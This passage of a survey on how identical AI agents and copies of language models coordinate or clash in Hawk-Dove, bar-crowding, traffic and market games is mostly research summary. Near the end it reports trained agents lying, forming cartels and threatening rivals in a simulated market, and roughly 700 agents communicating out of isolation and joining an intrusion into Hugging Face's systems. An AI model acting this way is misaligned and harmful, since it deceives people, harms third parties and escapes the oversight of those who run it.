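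Training can get stuck at the best shared mix even when the agents have the same goal. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) explained why in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. They proved that, in games where all players receive the same payoff, a shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change to it raises the payoff. No single player can then raise the payoff by changing its own strategy, however large the change.

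The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could improve the result by switching to some action, and every player instead shifts a tiny probability e towards that action. The chance that exactly one player's choice changes is roughly proportional to e, and the chance that two or more change is proportional to e², which is much smaller. The gain from single changes therefore outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones, so the small shared change raises the payoff after all.

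If both agents in the Chicken example receive the pair's total payoff, each gets −20 when both play Hawk, 3 when one does and 0 when neither does. When the other agent plays Hawk with probability q, Hawk earns 3 − 23q on average and Dove earns 3q. These are equal at q = 3/26, which is the best shared mix, so that mix is an equilibrium for a team, as the theorem requires, although it is not one for selfish agents.

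However, two agents can improve on the best shared mix by changing together in opposite directions. If one plays Hawk with probability 3/26 + e and the other with 3/26 − e, the total payoff rises by 26e². If both move in the same direction, it falls by 26e². The best shared mix is therefore another saddle, and under a shared policy, training can move only in the direction in which the mix is a peak. Emmons and colleagues proved that, except in games with certain ties, the best shared strategy is stable against such opposite changes only if it involves no randomising.

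One example has two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both serve the same one. With a shared policy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average of 1.5. Both taxis must then change to raise that average. Retraining only one would bring no improvement, because both destinations are equally good for it while the other taxi still tosses a coin.

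A team with a shared policy sometimes does better if its members don't attempt different roles. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If each robot chooses b at random one time in ten and c otherwise, they get the right combination only 39 per cent of the time, so they do better if all choose a. Having all choose a is also stable, since it involves no randomising.

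To estimate how often the problem arises, Emmons and colleagues searched for the best shared strategy in games with two to five players and two to five actions. When they drew the payoffs at random, that strategy was mixed, and therefore unstable, in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size of the game. It was never mixed in games that rewarded all players for choosing the same action. The problem is therefore common in games with random payoffs, but real tasks do not have random payoffs, so these figures do not measure how common it is in practice.

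### Labels and random numbers

The usual remedy is to give each agent a numbered label and add it to the agent's observations. A single policy can then contain a rule such as "agent 1 plays Hawk and agent 2 plays Dove". According to *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026), labels let identical agents learn specialised roles and make training more stable, but the policy then works only with a fixed number of labels, so engineers must retrain it for a larger or smaller network.

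*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) compared agents with and without labels. The agents shared one Q-learning network and had to reach a single goal on a grid. With labels, they coordinated reliably on small, uncrowded grids and failed on large or crowded ones. Without labels, the coordinated outcome disappeared and success no longer depended on crowding. Labels can therefore strongly affect agents that share a policy, but the result is only indirect evidence about opposite roles, because all the agents were trying to reach the same place.

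Permanent labels also make the same agent win every time. In the Chicken example, agent 1 would earn 5 in every contest and agent 2 would lose 2. If the agents drew new random numbers before each contest and the one with the higher number played Hawk, each would average 1.5. Maynard Smith thought rational players would use this kind of coin toss.

Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, built this idea into a shared policy. At every step each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it to the others. The network makes each agent disregard teammates with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number ignores all the others and the one with the lowest considers all of them. The agents have identical networks but process the situation differently because their numbers differ.

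In Patil and colleagues' simplest test, two agents earned a reward only if they chose different actions. Agents sharing a standard policy never succeeded when each took the action the policy rated highest, and succeeded half the time when they chose at random using the policy's probabilities. With the broadcast numbers, they succeeded every time. When the researchers replaced the numbers with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, the agents again succeeded only half the time. An agent therefore has to know how its random draw compares with the others', so private randomness is not enough.

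They also proved that the best possible chance of identical agents all choosing different actions equals the chance that their random numbers are all different. Two agents that each broadcast one random bit, a 0 or a 1, can succeed only half the time, while with ten bits each they can succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

Training may not find such a solution, even though it exists. If five agents must choose five different actions, random play succeeds less than 4 per cent of the time, and training failed even with extra rewards to guide it. The method also relies on agents announcing their numbers honestly. Teammates who share a goal gain nothing by cheating, but selfish players of Chicken would all have a reason to announce a high number.

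In many tasks, agents that share a policy need neither labels nor random numbers to behave differently, because they are in different places and so see different things. When Patil and colleagues had agents gather food that reappeared at random locations, the policy did about as well without its ordering by random numbers. The ordering mattered more when conditions changed. In a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, they trained the policy on teams of five units and then tested it, without further training, on teams of eight. With the ordering, the policy won 83 per cent of battles with teams of five and half of those with teams of eight. Without the ordering, it won 100 per cent of battles with teams of five but none with teams of eight.

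## Copies of one language model in games where they must differ, 2025 and 2026

A large language model is a neural network that has been trained on vast amounts of text and writes text piece by piece. Developers often run several copies of one model as agents, which carry out a task by choosing one action after another. The copies use the same network, so they resemble learning agents with a shared policy, except that their training is over before they meet. They can act differently only because of chance or differences in their inputs.

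If chance plays no part, two copies that read the same description of a Hawk-Dove contest make the same choice. If both fight and then learn only that both fought, they again have the same input and make the same choice. Repeating the game or making the copies more intelligent doesn't help, because both still think of the same plan at the same time. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical processors in a symmetrical network, such as a ring, cannot deterministically choose one of themselves as leader. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites her result to explain why copies of a language model interfere with each other.

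A label such as "player 1", a different position or a different history can separate the copies. Messages can too, as long as the copies don't all send the same one at the same time. The remaining possibility is randomness. The software that runs a language model normally draws each piece of text at random from the model's probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how random the draw is, much as in the Boltzmann rule for Q-learners.

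Two copies that choose independently, with the same odds over K options, pick the same option at least 1/K of the time, and exactly 1/K only if all the options are equally likely. With two options, Hawk and Dove, they take opposite roles in at most half their contests. Yuan and colleagues calculate the limit for two agents that must collect eight objects without ever choosing the same one. Their chance of choosing different objects is at most 7/8 on the first step, 5/6 on the second, 3/4 on the third and 1/2 on the last, which gives them at most a 27 per cent chance of finishing without a collision.

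### Naming a different city

Real models often fall well short of this limit. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. The instruction was to give any valid answer, to match an unseen partner's answer, or to differ from it. Each model answered each of the 12 questions 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two answers matched.

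| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

On average, copies were better than people at matching and much worse at differing. Two copies picking at random from 100 cities would name the same one only about once in 100 tries. Results varied widely between models, though. When they were supposed to differ, copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for copies of DeepSeek-R1. Models that write out their reasoning before answering generally did better.

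When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies matched only 12 per cent of the time, so the models had enough answers to choose from. In the main experiment, their written reasoning was mostly about finding an obscure answer, which works poorly if the other copy searches in the same way.

Other changes made less difference. Copies matched more often at the lowest temperature and less often at the highest. The decrease at the highest temperature was small enough to be due to chance, and people still did better. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself had little effect on average, although it helped models that answer without written reasoning. Giving the copies different personas, based on the age, occupation and other traits of the human participants, brought their results closer to people's, but they still did worse.

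### Games that reward matching, differing or yielding

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-round games. They told each copy that the other players ran the same model, and the copies could not communicate. In the two-player games, each copy saw the payoff table and reported the probability with which it would choose each action. The researchers varied the order of the actions so that a habit of picking the first one would not be mistaken for coordination.

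They scored each pair on a scale from −1, for the worst joint outcome, to 1, for the best. A score of 0 corresponds to the payoff in the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the running Hawk-Dove example, two copies that fought would score −1, and two copies that each played Hawk 40 per cent of the time would score 0. Two Doves would score 1, as would a Hawk and a Dove.

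Similar reasoning helped when the copies had to choose the same action. In the stag hunt, where cooperating gives the highest payoff but only if both players do it, the small models Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, several small models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, which is worse than they would have done by choosing at random.

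Scores in Chicken fell in between. Among the 11 freely downloadable models, they ranged from −0.21 to 0.76, with most near zero. Gemma 3 12B scored highest, although it was one of the worst at choosing different actions. This is probably because copies can do well in Chicken without differing, since two players that both yield avoid the crash. Sinishaw and colleagues do not print their Chicken payoffs, and whether successful copies both yielded or took opposite roles can't be determined from the scores alone.

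The two commercial models in the study did far better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 both in Chicken and in the games that reward players for choosing different actions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored perfectly in five of the seven types of game.

Randomness cannot explain such high scores. If a game has two actions and pays 1 for different choices and nothing for matching ones, a score of 0.86 means that the copies differ 93 per cent of the time. Copies that choose at random with the same odds differ at most 50 per cent of the time, so something must have distinguished these copies. The researchers' program queried them "as Players 1 and 2", and a model given its number can follow a rule such as "player 1 takes the first option". Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the small models' failures to the lack of a player number, which is hard to reconcile with the larger models' success. If the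 prompts did include the numbers, the experiment tested whether models use them, and the larger models did.

The researchers also had copies play in teams of two or three against another team. In teams, most of the small models scored below the equilibrium in most games, especially when there were three actions to choose from. The researchers did not test the commercial models in teams because it would have been too expensive.

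### Why a name is not enough

Yuan and colleagues tested labels more directly. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight objects. A copy could take a "competitive" object only by choosing it alone, so if both chose the same one, they wasted the step. They could take a "cooperative" object only if both chose it in the same step. Some episodes contained both kinds.

The researchers named one copy Leader and the other Follower. At temperature zero, the copies failed every competitive episode in the first test, with or without these names. The names distinguished the copies but did not assign objects to them. Both copies chose the most prominent object, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. A higher temperature made them choose differently on some steps, but it also did so when they needed to choose the same object.

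A common remedy is for each agent to predict the other's choice and respond in the best way to it. This raised success with competitive objects but lowered it with cooperative ones. The predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time for cooperative objects, where the copies succeeded without them, but only about 30 per cent of the time for competitive ones. For example, if each copy predicts that the other will take the red ball, both avoid it and may both choose the blue one.

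The researchers' remedy, called Theory of Scene, is a set of instructions that requires no further training. Before acting, each copy writes down whether the roles already divide the work, and whether the objects require the agents to act together, split up or take turns. It then divides the work for the whole team using something both agents can see, such as the alphabetical order of the colours, and takes the part assigned to its name. If the balls are competitive, the Leader might take the first half of the alphabetical list and the Follower the second half. If they are cooperative, both start with the first ball on the list.

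The table shows how often the copies collected all eight objects at a temperature of 0.7.

| Method | Competitive | Cooperative | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, ordinary reasoning | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Names, predicting the other agent | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene without names | 13% | 100% | 28% |
| Theory of Scene with names | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Without names, the instructions made competitive collisions more likely, because both copies worked out the same division and took the same part. Numbers worked as well as names, with 99 per cent success on competitive objects. With three other models, the full method also succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time in every setting.

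Different inputs can also make copies choose differently, even when they need to choose the same object. When each agent saw the objects listed in a different order, ordinary reasoning succeeded with competitive objects 92 per cent of the time, up from 41 per cent, because each copy chose the most prominent object on its own list. With cooperative objects, its success rate fell from 97 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Theory of Scene still succeeded 99 per cent of the time with competitive objects and 92 per cent with cooperative ones, because the copies could sort the names alphabetically however they were listed.

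This remedy works much like the Bourgeois strategy, except that both agents succeed when they collect all the objects. In the Hawk-Dove game, a Dove that meets a Hawk gets nothing, and permanent names would make the same copy the Dove every time.

In another of the researchers' tests, the agents' interests partly conflicted. Five copies drew on a shared pool of resources, such as fish, that collapsed if they took too much, and each gained only from its own harvest. With Theory of Scene, the pool lasted an average of 85 per cent of the 12 rounds, compared with 32 per cent when the copies predicted one another. A copy that expected the others to harvest heavily had a reason to harvest first. But the copies could take equal shares, so none had to accept a losing role.

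### Getting out of step

Whoever sets up a game can give identical agents different labels, but agents that interact repeatedly may also come to differ through their own histories. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed copies of a model on a ring of 3, 5 or 11 positions. Each copy had to choose one of two colours and avoid matching its neighbours. If all the copies start red and all switch, they all become blue, and switching again makes them all red. Because each ring has an odd number of positions, the best possible result is one matching pair of neighbours.

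Each copy saw its own and its neighbours' past colours and could write notes for its next turn. On a scale where 0 means no improvement on the starting state and 100 means the best possible result in every round, copies of OpenAI's o3 scored between 58 and 73, depending on the ring. Copies of the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano scored below 5. In their notes, the o3 copies first wrote a rule to avoid their neighbours' colours and later added one to wait a turn before switching.

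Waiting breaks the loop only if some copies wait while others switch. Chance could make them differ, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1. Every copy also saw an identification number. In a small additional test, copies of GPT-5.1 used a rule that the copy with the lowest number switches and the others stay.

A simple program that did no reasoning scored between 75 and 83, better than o3 on every ring. In this program, each position updated its colour with a fixed probability of 30 per cent. The o3 copies were better than the program at staying put once they had reached a good arrangement. Copies of o3-mini, a weaker model, had always failed on the three-position ring, but they escaped the loop in two of three trials when they started with o3's notes.

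Agents that recognise a loop do not always escape it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents had to coordinate their guesses. Qwen3 often wrote in its reasoning that the group was oscillating, but it could not work out how the other agents would change their guesses and kept repeating the same reasoning.

Engineers can make identical agents behave differently more reliably by designing their controls to push them apart. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite reports of self-driving cars from the same company blocking one another at narrow junctions. In their simplest example, two identical robots must go to different charging bays. Each robot keeps a number that measures how far it leans towards one bay, and adjusts it in response to the other's movements. Above a critical sensitivity,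 a slight lean in one robot pushes the other the opposite way, until they settle on different bays. Two Q-learners separate in a similar way when their temperature falls below a threshold. A small disturbance still has to start the process, because two perfectly balanced robots would stay balanced.

### Too many at the bar

The El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, involves a larger group. A bar is pleasant only if it isn't crowded. If everyone predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the bar is crowded, so a prediction that everyone shares turns out to be wrong.

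In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to use a limited resource. With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent. Agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent of rounds on average.

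That comparison is demanding because the payoffs gave the agents a reason to go more than half the time. An agent earned 1 for going when there was room or for staying away when the resource was overloaded, and lost 1 otherwise. If the other three agents decide by coin toss, going wins half the time, while staying away wins only when all three go, one time in eight. If all four use the same odds, then in equilibrium each goes about 65 per cent of the time and the resource is overloaded in 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as selfish agents that randomise. The larger models did worse, but model size may not be the reason, because their runs may also have differed in other ways, such as the personalities the researchers assigned to the agents.

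Mori and Johnson used a program to sort their 154 agents into three types. About half went in 85 per cent of rounds on average, a quarter in 59 per cent and a quarter in 20 per cent. This is weak evidence that identical agents divide into types, because the researchers had set the program to produce three groups and the agents were not identical. The agents came from three companies' models, and many had instructions to be, for example, cautious or optimistic. Of the cautious agents, 58 per cent ended up in the group that went least often, while 73 per cent of the optimists ended up in the group that went most often.

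In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random points on a grid with a bar in the middle. The copies began with no memories and had the same instructions, apart from their names and positions. They could exchange messages with others nearby. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more copies were inside. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above that limit.

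Some copies stayed outside until the end. In one run, a copy repeatedly left the crowded bar and sent messages saying it was making room for others. Copies that had been inside for a long time when the bar first became crowded were more likely to stay. This resembles respect for ownership among animals, although something else may have made those copies both arrive early and stay late.

The copies behaved differently without having different personalities, but this doesn't show that stable types formed. The account of the copy that made room comes from a single run, and most copies changed their behaviour with their situation. The researchers also didn't assign any payoffs, so we can't check whether the copies outside did as well as those inside, as they would in a stable mixture of fixed types.

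Letting the copies see more of one another's past choices can make crowding worse. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran 20-round games among ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy saw its own history and a summary of the previous round, and the researchers varied how many of the others' past choices it could see. In their version of El Farol, the group tended to do worse when its members saw more. Copies that react to the same crowded night all stay away on the next one, so seeing past choices makes copies behave differently only if they see different histories. The decline was uneven, and the study tested only this model.

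### Choosing as if for both copies

Likeness is an obstacle in all these games, but copies might also be able to make use of it. Suppose a copy knows that its opponent runs the same model with the same input. Whatever probability p of playing Hawk it settles on, its twin will settle on too. It is then in effect choosing for both of them, and its average payoff is the same as in a population with a share p of Hawks:

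V/2 − Cp²/2.

This payoff is highest at p = 0, so both copies should play Dove, which earns them 2 each in the running example instead of 1.2.

The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. It also follows from evidential decision theory, under which an agent considers what its own choice reveals about the choices of others. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes. A causal reasoner would argue that it cannot affect its twin's choice, and that if the twin plays Dove, Hawk earns 4 and Dove only 2.

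The evidential argument is more convincing for copies than for people, because copies run the same program, while people can only guess how similarly they think. If the program is deterministic and the inputs are identical, a copy that plays Hawk in the hope of meeting a Dove will always meet another Hawk. Copies that accept the argument also earn more than copies that reject it.

The argument for yielding to a copy is risky when an agent is unsure how closely its opponent resembles it. Two Doves are not in a Nash equilibrium, so an opponent that only resembles a copy can gain by playing Hawk against an agent that always yields. A different model version or a few extra words in the prompt may be enough to change the opponent's choice. Even exact copies can act differently when each samples its action at random from the same probabilities.

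Even when both copies accept the argument, they haven't decided which of them gets the prize. The payoff of V/2 assumes that two Doves settle the matter without loss, but if the prize is indivisible, one of them still has to give up before the other. Suppose instead that two Doves both leave and the prize goes to waste. The shared payoff is then

pV − p²(V + C)/2,

which is highest at p = V/(V + C), or 29 per cent Hawk in the example. Copies that reason this way would randomise and earn 0.57 on average. They would leave the prize behind in about half their contests and fight in 8 per cent. If they could instead take opposite roles according to a fresh coin toss that both could see, they would average 2.

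Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues extended the argument to players that are only partly alike in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). Let b be the probability that, if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. A strategy is stable if no change would raise a player's expected payoff under that assumption. At b = 0 this is the ordinary condition for a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 each player chooses as if choosing for both.

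We can apply this definition to Hawk-Dove. If both players play Hawk with probability p, a small increase in one player's probability raises its payoff at the rate (V − Cp)/2. The chance that the other player does the same lowers it at the rate b(V + Cp)/2. The two balance when

p = (V/C)(1 − b)/(1 + b).

With V = 4 and C = 10, the Hawk probability falls from 40 per cent at b = 0 to 13 per cent at b = 0.5 and 4 per cent at b = 0.8.

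To find out whether models reason like this, Kundu and colleagues told nine of them how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Most of the tests used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who make the same choice do best if they cooperate. Six models never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity and always did at 100, and most of them switched in the middle of the range. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and in its written reasoning it treated the other player's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and not at all at 100.

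In Chicken, the similarity score affected the models' choices mainly when it was low. The formula suggests this is because players already yield nearly every time at higher scores, so raising the score further can change little. The payoffs are equivalent to V = 2 and C = 20, which gives a Hawk probability of only 10 per cent at b = 0 and 3 per cent at b = 0.5.

Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. The models cooperated about as much with a stranger whose choices seemed correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. Cooperation depended on the expected correlation between the choices, which is what the evidential argument requires.

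However, the models often respond to similarity scores even when no such correlation exists. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict a player's choice. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally disregarded these scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

Models can also overestimate how well they can predict their own copies. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), one agent had to inform another by either revealing the answer for a lower payoff or sending an ambiguous signal that worked only if both read it the same way. Telling the agents that both ran the same model made coordination worse. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-32B-Think had chosen to reveal one of the answers more than 95 per cent of the time, but now did so only about half the time. The agents relied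 on signals that seemed natural to them, but their copies often read those signals differently.

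## Does the biological result carry over to groups of working AI agents? The evidence of 2026

In most experiments with copies of a language model, researchers set up a game and chose its rewards. Working agents share a codebase, a computing budget or a calendar, and no one specifies their payoffs. They will settle into a stable mixture of Hawks and Doves, or into roles that avoid fights, only if something in their environment substitutes for the conditions that produce these results in animals.

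| What the result needs | In animals | Possible counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs change how common each behaviour is | Successful animals leave more offspring | Training updates, users switching between agents, copying of successful set-ups |
| Repeated meetings | Many contests in a lifetime | Many tasks, and memory within a task |
| Individuals that vary independently | Separate genes or separate random choices | Different models, prompts or histories |
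| For a convention, a role both sides can see | Who arrived first | Who wrote a file, who leads the team |

The task itself must also reward whichever behaviour is rarer. Without that, selection tends to make a population uniform.

### Selection among models and prompts

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that small language models can reproduce with inherited variation, and that selection improves how well they reproduce. The same paper describes lineages that compete for computing power and energy as "still far off". For now, a behaviour becomes more common among agents mainly because people train agents to show it, or buy or copy agents that already do.

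Training can change behaviour quickly. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained its Claude model on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. In a simulated market, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. When Anthropic left this training out for a later model, Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is closer to breeding than to natural selection, because the developer decided which behaviour to keep. A training update also changes every copy of the new model at once, so it does not by itself produce a mixture of behaviours.

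Copying successful set-ups comes closer to natural selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, had 20 agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, errors were free, but an agent paid 1 for every token, or piece of text, it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

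In the first market, an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, and average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the second, agents wrote about half as much by the end, and accuracy fell to 10 per cent because they no longer worked the problems through. The agents had no memory and never learned the rules or their results, so individual agents could not have adapted. In a control without payments, where agents were replaced at random, accuracy rose to 67 per cent. That rise could be due to chance, but the rewording may also have led agents to write out more of their working, so selection may not explain all of the improvement in the first market.

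An agent's income in these markets did not depend on what the other agents did, so a rare prompt gained no advantage from being rare. The whole final population descended from a single original agent in eight of the ten runs of the second market, but this never happened in the control.

Payoffs do depend on other agents in Willis, Zhao and colleagues' *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They simulated 512 users, each with one of three models and an instruction to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models wrote their strategies in advance as short programs. After playing in groups, each user compared payoffs with another user and was more likely to copy the other's model and instruction if the other had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations in three games. Welfare ranges from 0 (the worst possible total payoff) to 100 (the best).

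| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public fund | 60% | 65 | 89% | 4 |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 82% | 57 | 91% | 23 |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 44% | 91 | 81% | 15 |

The disaster game is the most like Hawk-Dove. In each round, a player either contributes 1 unit or keeps it, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes. Once enough others contribute, a player does better by keeping the unit, so in one kind of equilibrium exactly half the group contributes. Contributing uses up 1 unit, and it earns the player 2 only if it brings the group up to half, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of this is above one half. If the other players contribute independently with the same probability, that chance is at most 44 per cent in a group of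 4 and 10 per cent in a group of 64. Random choice therefore cannot sustain contributions in a single round, and large groups fall further short of the chance needed. The strategies in the simulation could also react to earlier rounds, so this is only part of the explanation.

Willis and colleagues note that their model leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching. They present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

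A model's success can also depend on which agents it competes with. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents had to pay 120 units into a pool or risk losing whatever they had kept. The researchers measured how five commercial models did against one another and then simulated copying. When the whole population was one group, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which paid least, because an agent that pays less than its groupmates always keeps more than they do. With 30 agents in random groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which paid exactly its share, unless the risk of loss was low. When there are several groups, a model that makes its own group fail falls behind agents in the others.

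This simulation could not have revealed a lasting mixture because it assumes that a new model either takes over or dies out before the next one arrives. An earlier study, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), allowed mixtures. It applied the replicator equation to cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents, all based on the model Kimi-K2. In one of its games, the payoff-maximisers took over for most starting mixtures.

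Real users might favour either common or rare types. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that some agents may work best with their own kind, which would help whichever type is common, while others may do well by exploiting the common type, which would help them while they are rare. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) expects users to move towards agents that have served them well, but warns that signs of popularity could concentrate the market further. Neither paper measures which effect is stronger.

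It also matters how often copies meet each other. Suppose that a share r of each agent's contests are against its own type and the rest are against agents drawn at random. With V = 4, C = 10 and a share x of Hawks, Hawk's advantage over Dove becomes

(1 − r)(2 − 5x) − 5r.

With r = 0, the balance is the usual 40 per cent Hawk. With r = 0.2 it drops to 15 per cent, and once r exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29), Hawks disappear. As r rises, Hawks meet other Hawks more often and suffer more from their own aggression. A developer that tests a model only against its own copies would therefore tend to reject aggressive behaviour that might succeed against other companies' models.

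### Copies that react together

Selection can maintain a mixture of behaviours only if the population contains different types, or if copies randomise with suitable odds. Copies of one model often neither differ nor randomise in this way. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose the same name. In another test, agents could build anything they found impressive, and more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

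Similar choices do more damage when a resource is scarce. Anthropic also had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

The queue may have been closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma than to Hawk-Dove. In Hawk-Dove, an animal surrounded by Hawks does better to yield, but an agent that asked less often might have got nothing. If so, every agent had a reason to push, however many others did. Anthropic does not report how a more restrained agent would have fared.

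*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a traffic experiment with clear payoffs. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads each day. A road used by a share s of the drivers took 20 + 80s minutes, so the less popular road was always faster. With an even split, trips would average 60 minutes.

Without a traffic report, nearly all the copies changed roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. Leaving a slow road makes sense for one driver, but when 30 of 50 drivers are on it, only five need to leave. Hawk-Dove players would have the same problem if they all switched to whichever strategy would have scored higher last time. They would alternate between all Hawk and all Dove and average −0.5 per contest in the running example, compared with 1.2 at the mixed equilibrium.

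When a daily message named the less crowded road, the average trip fell to 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the copies stayed on the same crowded road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver who switched alone would have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes. None of the ten populations left this pattern within 100 rounds.

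Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it throughout the session, so the groups contained something like fixed types. Nearly all the copies, by contrast, avoided the tip.

Ezaki and colleagues also mixed people and copies. The table gives average travel times under the warning. The first and last rows come from separate groups of the same size.

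| Copies among 20 drivers | Copies' average trip | People's average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62 minutes |
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 67 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 20 | 96 minutes | – |

As the share of copies rose, the copies did worse and the people did better, which is negative frequency dependence between two types of driver. If people could decide each day whether to let a copy choose for them, and cared only about travel time, the share of copies would probably fall to about a quarter of drivers, where the two types did equally well. Nobody in the experiment had that choice, so the payoffs favoured the rare type but could not change how common each type was.

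The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also lengthened trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by three to five minutes. Newer models are not necessarily better at spreading out. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning. Trips were shorter when copies received different inputs. When 5 of 20 copies received the tip and warning and the others received the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no copies received the warning and 95 when all of them did.

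Agents can also become more alike by observing one another. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task, each in its own isolated environment. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) recounts that about 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson reports that the agents found a way to exchange messages, and that one justified continuing by saying its peers were doing the same. If a behaviour attracts more agents as it spreads, variety shrinks, the reverse of what happens in Hawk-Dove. But investigators also documented refusals and restraint, so the agents did not all act alike.

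### What agents learn within a task

Like an animal that meets many opponents before selection acts on the results, an agent can play many rounds within a task. If it remembers them, it might adjust without any selection. The traffic experiment allowed for this by showing each copy its own road and travel time for the previous five days. Under the warning, copies changed roads after every fast trip but after only 3 per cent of slow ones. Someone learning from experience would change roads after slow trips and stay on the same road after fast ones.

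Huynh and colleagues found a similar lack of adjustment. Four of their five models paid about the same into the pool at every level of risk above zero, although paying was worthwhile for the group only when the risk of loss was at least one half. Three of these models could usually identify the choice with the higher expected payoff, but this hardly affected what they paid. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), higher stakes made language models more cooperative overall, while an evolutionary model predicted more defection. The paper presents this comparison as only descriptive, because the evolutionary model describes selection among rules, while the language models were fixed.

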